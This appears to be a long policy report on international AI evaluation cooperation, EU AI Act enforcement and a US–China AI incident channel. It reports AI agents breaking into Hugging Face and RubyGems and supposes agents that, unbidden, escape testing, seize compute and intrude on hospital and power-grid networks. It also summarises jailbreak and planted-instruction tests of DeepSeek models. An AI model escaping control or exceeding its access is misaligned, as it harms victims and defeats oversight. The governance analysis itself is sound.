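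*OmnilingualGAIA2*, a later study by researchers at Meta (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), gave a clearer answer than the Network did on how language affects agents' performance. It tested seven newer agents in ten languages other than English, and they scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English. Larger models didn't close the gap. Most of the translations were done by machine, which may account for some of the gap.

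### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and limited it to tests that a computer can grade. Its main recommendations are:

- Decide beforehand why you are testing and exactly which ability you want to measure.
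- Inspect the questions, and check whether the best models already get nearly all of them right or may have seen them in training.
- Score every model in the same way, but adapt the prompts to each model if you want to know the most it can do.
- Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another.
- Record every setting, including whether safeguards were on and which company was hosting the model, and keep full logs.
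- Run each question several times, compare automated grades with human ones on a sample, and read transcripts for cheating.

The 2024 reading scores would have been much easier to interpret if each institute had stated beforehand what it was trying to find out. The advice to keep separate sets of questions is harder to put into practice. As a rule of thumb, members suggest using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With a set of 40 hacking challenges, that leaves eight to twelve for the final score, so a single challenge would move the result by roughly ten percentage points. The members acknowledge that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, but hard, realistic tests tend to have few questions.

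The guidance leaves out most tests for the risks that worry governments. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps a novice do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although the founding statement had promised shared approaches to this.

Members also say they don't know whether a cheaper, smaller version of a test is good enough, or how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when nothing in its output reveals it. In February they had published a longer list of open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It included how to test whole AI systems and how much to disclose about a dangerous ability.

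UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three institutes have since proposed. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system in realistic surroundings and judging both its results and how it reached them. Canada's favours publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding hazardous test questions and jailbreaks. France's advises evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and go further only if the results could change a decision. The Network plans to work on agents next.

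### What a network without powers can do

The Network's most useful product is agreement on methods, and some of it has reached the companies. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the joint testing when discussing safeguards that weaken outside English. The exercises also built some trust between governments. Singapore let two others review its code and published both its first score and the corrected one.

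The exercises have given some members more training than others. Adan and colleagues looked up what each member did and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading system. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether they wanted to, and Canada's case suggests that a lack of money isn't the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues recommend letting every participant use the models directly and lead part of the exercise. This would be fairly cheap when the models are open, and an institute that has run a test once can repeat it when the next model comes out.

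The Network can't obtain unreleased models. All the models it has named were already public, and membership didn't help Britain when the White House asked companies to hold models back from AISI. The Network also can't make developers fix problems. After the second exercise, the institutes offered developers "potential learnings" but didn't say which of the two models had done worse, so customers couldn't use the results to put pressure on the weaker model's developer.

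The Network couldn't easily handle secret information. Only four of its ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and its founding statement contains no rules for classified material. For example, if CAISI learned that a model could defeat a common kind of encryption, it couldn't responsibly share that at a Network meeting.

### Should it stick to measurement?

The network has no powers, so it has good reason to concentrate on measurement. Kenya, the European Union and the Trump administration disagree about regulation, but they can all use a test that gives consistent results. The narrower remit probably also makes it easier for the United States to stay, since CAISI's duties include measurement and don't mention safety. If it left, the other nine members would lose the government closest to most of the frontier developers.

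The drawback is that members may perfect tests without asking what they are for. At San Diego they couldn't settle whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures might cause harm. That question can reasonably stay open for a maths benchmark, but a minister reading the results of a hacking test needs to know whether a score of 60% means that hospitals are in danger. The network can't help with that if its members won't discuss interpretation. The choice of what to measure isn't neutral either, since the third exercise included Kenya's fraud tasks only because Kenyan staff wrote them.

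Measurement includes testing safeguards and finding out how much a model helps a novice. The Network can do both under its new name, so the narrow guidance of July 2026 limits it more than the loss of the word "safety" does.

### Should China join?

Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" from the founding members, since it had attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The case for admitting China has grown stronger as Chinese open models have spread and closed most of the gap with American ones. Chinese institutes are well placed to question the developers of those models, and common methods would make their results easier to compare with other members' results. The Network's work is also unusually safe to share, because most of it uses public questions and the members publish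 what they learn.

The United States would almost certainly object to China joining, since it takes part to counter authoritarian influence. Members also learn most when they show each other unfinished code and embarrassing errors, which American staff would be unlikely to do in front of a Chinese delegation. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities can also help a developer build a stronger product. The published guidance already describes the basic techniques, but members may know more than they have written down.

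Full membership for China would therefore probably lose the Network more American cooperation than it gained from China. Cooperation short of membership looks more promising, and the organisers of the San Francisco meeting set a precedent by inviting scientists from governments outside the Network. The prompts from the second exercise are online, so a Chinese institute could run them in Mandarin and publish its scores. If its scores differed from the Network's, both sides could compare code and transcripts, as Singapore did with the Americans and the British over its 89.9% result.

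## The European Union's binding rules and the US objection to them

The European Union, a member of the Network, can do much more than compare tests. Under its AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents, give examiners access to its model and pay a fine. The law applies to any company in the world whose models have users in the EU. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government sees the law largely as a burden on American industry.

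### What a frontier developer has to do

The Act's strictest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

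The European Commission (2025) published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It then lists that model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Its security plans must address spies, disgruntled employees and a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

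The company puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by launch day. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. By then, American agencies may already have had access to the model itself for 30 days. The AI Office gets its information later, but the developer is under a legal duty and can't decline to take part.

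### The AI Office's powers and first steps

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

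An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received them. The August date looks right, because the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in August that the Commission had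 just used its powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the post appeared before OpenAI made its report.

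OpenAI filed no formal report on a second case. Independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm the allegation and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act doesn't make clear how bad an incident must be before a company has to report it, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

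The Commission toughened its language in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced and to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission had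 not publicly carried out evaluations or imposed fines.

One legal reason for caution is that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it may not cover models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that developers may not have to report future ones. That break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, and OpenAI would have had a better claim to the exemption if only the unreleased model had been involved.

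The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). A unit of 36 can check some of what developers tell it but can't rerun most of their tests.

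### The American objection and the European reply

The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since its first weeks. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. Later that month President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at these companies. The same policy extends to AI testing through CAISI, which has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

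The economic argument against European rules is that they raise American companies' costs and so help China. Nagrath (2026) makes this case in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She says the Act burdens American firms disproportionately, and asks Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with the US government.

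American firms bear most of the cost of the rules for frontier models mainly because they build most of the models. The same duties apply to Mistral in Paris and to any Chinese developer with European users. Nagrath's complaint about complexity is stronger. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

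Virkkunen has replied that sensible regulation helps innovation because people are more willing to use technology they trust (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She has also argued that Americans are getting the same protections anyway, through their courts and state laws. She made that second argument at a summit where the US government was arguing the opposite, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

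California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but their reporting duties are much narrower than Europe's. The Trump administration objects to state rules as well as to foreign regulation of American companies. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

This dispute leaves little room for the AI Office and CAISSI to work together. In July 2024 the heads of the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute opened a technical dialogue in Washington, starting with subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated content. There is no public sign that the dialogue has continued under CAISI or CAISSI, or that the two bodies have agreed to test a model together, as the American and British institutes did. Both still belong to the Network, but the Americans did not take part in the Network's 2025 hacking tests, which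 the AI Office helped to run.

### One incident, three deadlines

This lack of contact could cause harm. Suppose, for example, that a German company uses an agent built on a released American model to maintain its software. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a hospital group's network and copies patient records. On 1 March 2027, the American developer learns that its model was involved.

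The EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act might each require a report. The EU code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
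| Main deadline | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The EU code gives developers two days to report that a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

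If nobody is hurt, the AI Office should receive a report by 6 March, but the two states may never receive one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the two states and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three require actual harm, ranging from an injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Copying hospital records probably wouldn't meet any of these definitions.

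If the agent also shuts down a ventilator and injures a patient, the state laws do cover the incident, because the developer has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt. The developer should then notify New York by 4 March, two days before the Brussels deadline, and California by 16 March, or much sooner if other patients are still in danger.

No federal law sets a deadline for telling CAISI or the NSA. In practice, the developer might well call them first, since it depends on the US government's goodwill and already has contacts there. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their discoveries in cryptography.

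A company's first report under the European rules can be short. It covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can say what it doesn't know yet and analyze the cause later. It must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia about its agent because it wanted to give a full account, but it could have met rules like these with what it knew on the first day.

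### What each authority could pass on

The AI Office might want to warn American hospitals that use the same software. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" after signing a confidentiality arrangement with them. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone. A lawyer could perhaps interpret the phrase broadly enough to include it, but the two sides would do better to settle that before an emergency. Without an arrangement, the office could still issue a general warning that left out the company's secrets.

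California may send an incident report to the federal government, its own legislature and governor, and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Officials must consider the risks to national security before they send a report. Foreign governments know least about the models that companies use internally, and Arnold and Llerena find that some state laws also restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of that use.

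US classification rules would affect some parts of the report more than others. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If the developer's own logs show how the agent got into the hospital, the company can describe the flaw to Brussels even if the NSA has known about it for years and wants to keep it secret. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created, even if a private company creates it.

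Now suppose the developer asks the NSA for help, and a company engineer with a security clearance learns that the same flaw exists in three other products. Because that information came from the government, the engineer would commit a crime by telling the AI Office. The EU code handles this situation poorly. It lets companies remove material from their Model Reports when national security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions needed to comply with other EU law. The company would presumably obey the law that could send its engineer to prison and leave the information out of its incident report, and the AI Office might not notice the omission.

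Some dangers wouldn't lead to a report. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography without breaking into anything. The discovery was extremely important to European governments, but it's hard to call it a "serious incident" under the code. The AI Office could ask about such discoveries in an information request, but it would need to know enough to ask about them.

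### How aviation regulators rely on each other

The EU and the United States have already solved a similar problem for aircraft. Under an agreement in force since 2011, each side relies on much of the other's certification work. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates the certificate, accepting most of the FAA's findings and concentrating on features that are new or unusual. The FAA does the same for new Airbus aircraft certified by EASA. This spares manufacturers a second full certification, and it works because the two sides have very similar technical standards and each can ground an aircraft.

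The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the weakness of relying on someone else's safety checks. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, didn't fully understand how powerful the software had become. It certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

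EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did. It refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the repair and conducted its own design review and flight tests. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some additional conditions. The agreement stayed in place, but EASA has since examined more of the safety-critical systems on new American aircraft itself, including the flight controls of Boeing's 777X.

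EASA didn't have to start checking everything to get most of the benefit of a full review. Suppose each regulator misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If the second regulator accepts all the first one's work, 10% get through. If both check everything independently, 1% get through. If the second regulator rechecks only the systems where 80% of dangerous flaws occur, the share is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.8%. Rechecking helps less if both regulators use the same methods and so miss the same flaws.

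The same danger exists in AI, where developers run most of the tests themselves. If an American agency accepted a developer's results and the AI Office then accepted the agency's approval, the developer would be the only one of the three to have tested the model.

### What an agreement on AI would need

An aviation-style agreement would need an American body that can refuse to approve a model, and none exists. CAISI tests models with their developers' consent, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing under its review. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't create one either, because it relies on companies to police themselves, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) pointed out.

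Congress could create such a body. On 24 September, Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump could still veto it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss AI governance with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time.

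The two sides would also need common tests. Aviation regulators spent decades aligning their standards, whereas three friendly AI institutes each got a different score when they tested one model on the same maths problems. An agreement would have to specify the questions, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on, and it couldn't include the NSA's secret benchmark. It would also have to work fast, because a frontier model can have a successor in three months, and EASA took almost two years to clear the repaired MAX.

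A less ambitious kind of recognition looks more practical. Under a 1998 US–EU agreement, the EU accepts reports from approved American laboratories showing that telecommunications equipment meets European requirements. NIST, CAISI's parent, helps to approve the laboratories. A similar arrangement could work for AI. NIST would approve American evaluators, who would run the tests that the EU code calls for, and the AI Office would accept the results, perhaps repeating a few of the most important tests itself. The United States wouldn't have to license any models. The administration might dislike helping companies comply with a law it opposes, but the arrangement would also cut their costs, which the administration says it wants to do.

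The two governments could agree on confidentiality rules first, since these are the easiest part. A short arrangement could name CAISI as a permitted recipient under Article 78(5), specify who may see an incident report, and let each side send the other an unclassified warning without explaining how it learned of the danger. If Washington refused, the AI Office could approach New York's Department of Financial Services, a regulator with experience of exchanging confidential information with foreign bank supervisors. The federal government might object to a state doing this, and New York could share only the information it collects under its own narrow law.

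### If companies follow European rules everywhere

Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a European risk assessment also covers the version sold in the United States, and it would be awkward to run a looser safety process outside Europe. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this helps to reduce systemic risks, and people outside Europe can read them too. Soon after the code came out, Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, suggested that it might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. If it does, Americans will get some of the benefit of European law without any agreement between the governments.

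Companies can avoid the European rules by not offering a model in Europe. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and a model that isn't on the European market doesn't need a European Model Report. Developers are more likely to restrict a model this way the more dangerous it is, so European procedures may have the least influence over the models governments worry about most.

Even a company that applies the code everywhere sends its full reports only to the AI Office. Proper testing by the developer makes an American hospital somewhat safer, but if the model breaks into a hospital in Germany, someone still has to warn the American one. Good corporate practice can reduce the need for regulators to accept each other's tests, but it doesn't give them a way to pass on warnings.

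## The US–China dialogue and its channel for reporting incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a dedicated channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The United States seems to have no such channel with the European Union, which it trusts far more than it trusts China. The US and Chinese governments each described the channel in a single sentence, and neither has published rules for using it.

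### The first talks

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted to manage the technology's risks, while the Chinese saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The two sides never held a second round.

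That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and American officials had been urging China to match it.

The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had recommended continuing it. The article also reports that the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 alarmed both governments and revived the idea of an emergency channel. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026).

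### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. They were meeting at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan for talks that also covered trade. Bessent wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips, which Beijing most wanted to discuss, were excluded.

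Xi arrived in Washington three days later. He called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their meetings ended on 25 September with no formal agreement on AI, but late that night the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing published its own version the next day.

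Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had made another agreement, this one on military AI.

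| Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The United States proposed alerts about AI incidents | The talks covered AI, with no mention of the proposal |
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on "SI", next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "AI", next meeting in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| 10 November | The dialogue should cover testing before release and human control | No matching list of topics |
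| 19–20 November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

The September agreement is therefore the only one that both governments have put in writing, and they issued separate statements with no signed text. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "AI" throughout *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The wording itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for something Xi is supposed to have accepted.

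*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account included only the broader principle that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

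Bessent also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", but didn't define "major". "Involved" is equally vague, because an officer who approves 100 machine-chosen targets an hour is involved in every decision but has 36 seconds for each.

### Who runs the channel

Neither government has explained why the US Treasury leads. The simplest explanation is that Bessent was already negotiating with He Lifeng about trade, and both men have direct access to their presidents. The Treasury also has some responsibility for AI security, since it helps develop the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. But it isn't a crisis centre, and the arrangement ties AI safety to trade. If Beijing cancels Bessent's next meeting over a tariff dispute, it may cancel the AI talks too.

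CAISI has no announced part in the dialogue, though it would be the obvious body to exchange testing methods. That role would be awkward, because its mandate also includes searching Chinese models for backdoors and assessing China's progress in AI. The NSA and CISA have no announced part either, though they would probably have to judge whether a Chinese warning was true. The NSA may also know the most about any intruder in an American network, but Chinese officials would hardly trust what it told them, because it spies on them.

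On the Chinese side, responsibility is spread over several bodies:

- He Lifeng handles economic talks with the United States and received the September proposal.
- The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates chatbots and oversees CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shapes industrial policy for AI and collects reports of software flaws, which companies must send it within 48 hours.
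- The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings together institutes such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is the closest match for CAISSI, but it is a network of researchers with no authority over an emergency.

China's military and Ministry of State Security would matter in a crisis, but neither has a public role in the dialogue. CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, complains that Beijing has not set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to propose most of the topics.

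### One incident, four gaps

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain what counts as a reportable incident, who staffs the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The governments also haven't explained how they would check a message.

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased AI agent in San Francisco on a Friday morning. At 1 a.m. on Saturday, Beijing time, the agent escapes from its test environment and looks for computing power. By 3 a.m. it has entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, though it hasn't switched anything off. At 5 a.m. the company's engineers notice what they take to be a skilled intruder working from American servers. The developer discovers the escape at 6 a.m. and by 9 a.m. has traced the agent to the electricity company.

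The first issue is how serious an incident must be before it is reported through the channel. No federal law requires a developer to tell Washington about an incident. If it does, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Bessent spoke of national security events in September and of "serious" incidents in November. An American official might see an incident as the theft of some computing time, while a Chinese official would see it as an American intruder in the power grid. If the threshold were very low, the people reading the alerts might miss an important one. Ten developers each reporting one minor escape a fortnight would produce 260 alerts a year.

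Someone also has to be at work, but it's Friday evening in Washington, and a Treasury team that negotiates tariffs may have gone home. The Chinese government probably already knows about the incident, because Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. It could have known for three hours before the developer identified the victim.

Even if the warning gets through, China might ask the developer to shut the agent down, or ask which software flaw it used, which American officials might not want to reveal. China might also cut the grid's connections to the outside world or start searching American networks for the source. Without agreed steps, each of these could look like preparation for an attack. Christopher LaRoche similarly warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria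 for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The hardest question is whether Beijing should believe a US message that an AI agent's intrusion was an accident, since a spy agency caught inside a power grid would say the same. Washington could announce the exact minute the intrusion would stop, but this would only prove that Americans controlled it. The agent's logs would be better evidence, though they could be forged and might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

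The timing of a warning may be the most useful evidence. A spy has no reason to report an operation that nobody has noticed, so a warning that arrives before the victim finds the intruder is fairly convincing. In this example, the chance to give such a warning had passed by 5 a.m., an hour before the developer knew anything was wrong, so better monitoring at the developer would have helped more than a faster channel between the two governments.

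### What earlier channels could and couldn't do

Commentators have compared the new channel to the Moscow hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The US and Soviet governments opened the hotline in August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

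The hotline worked well when both leaders wanted to avoid a mistake. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied over the hotline that the Afghan government had asked for help, which was false, as Carter said publicly.

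The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their warships had been shadowing each other, sometimes colliding, and practising attacks on each other at close range. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, use common signals, and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The officers could argue usefully about an incident because the agreement stated what captains weren't allowed to do. But it didn't settle where warships had a right to sail, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

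The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are probably a better model for AI than the hotline. The American centre is in the State Department. Duty officers staff the centres day and night and mostly exchange routine notices in fixed formats, such as advance warning of a missile test. These exchanges keep the equipment working and give each side practice in reading the other's messages. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election. Russia denied responsibility, so even a well-run centre couldn't settle who had interfered.

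Military lines of communication between the United States and China have a worse record. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The governments restored military contacts after a summit that November.

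Beijing refused these calls deliberately, not because equipment failed. Refusing a call is a way to show anger. Some Chinese analysts also compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed. On this view, a reliable line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, so Beijing has little reason to provide one.

China has a stronger reason to answer a call about an escaped AI agent, because the caller would be offering information that Chinese engineers need. The AI channel is more likely to fail because nobody calls than because nobody answers. A government whose company has caused an accident has to admit it to a rival, perhaps before anyone else knows, and may hope that the problem goes away. If each side had to send a short report every month, even an empty one, sending bad news would be less of a political event.

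In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The memorandum might help if an AI accident looked like a military attack, provided the officers on the military line knew about messages sent through the AI channel.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models without China's help

The United States can learn a good deal about Chinese models without a dialogue. Many of the best ones are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without asking permission.

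In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of which measured ability and cost. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

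CAISI also tested security by giving the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak attached. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI set up agents in a simulated environment and planted hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware. On a final set of questions testing for political bias, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

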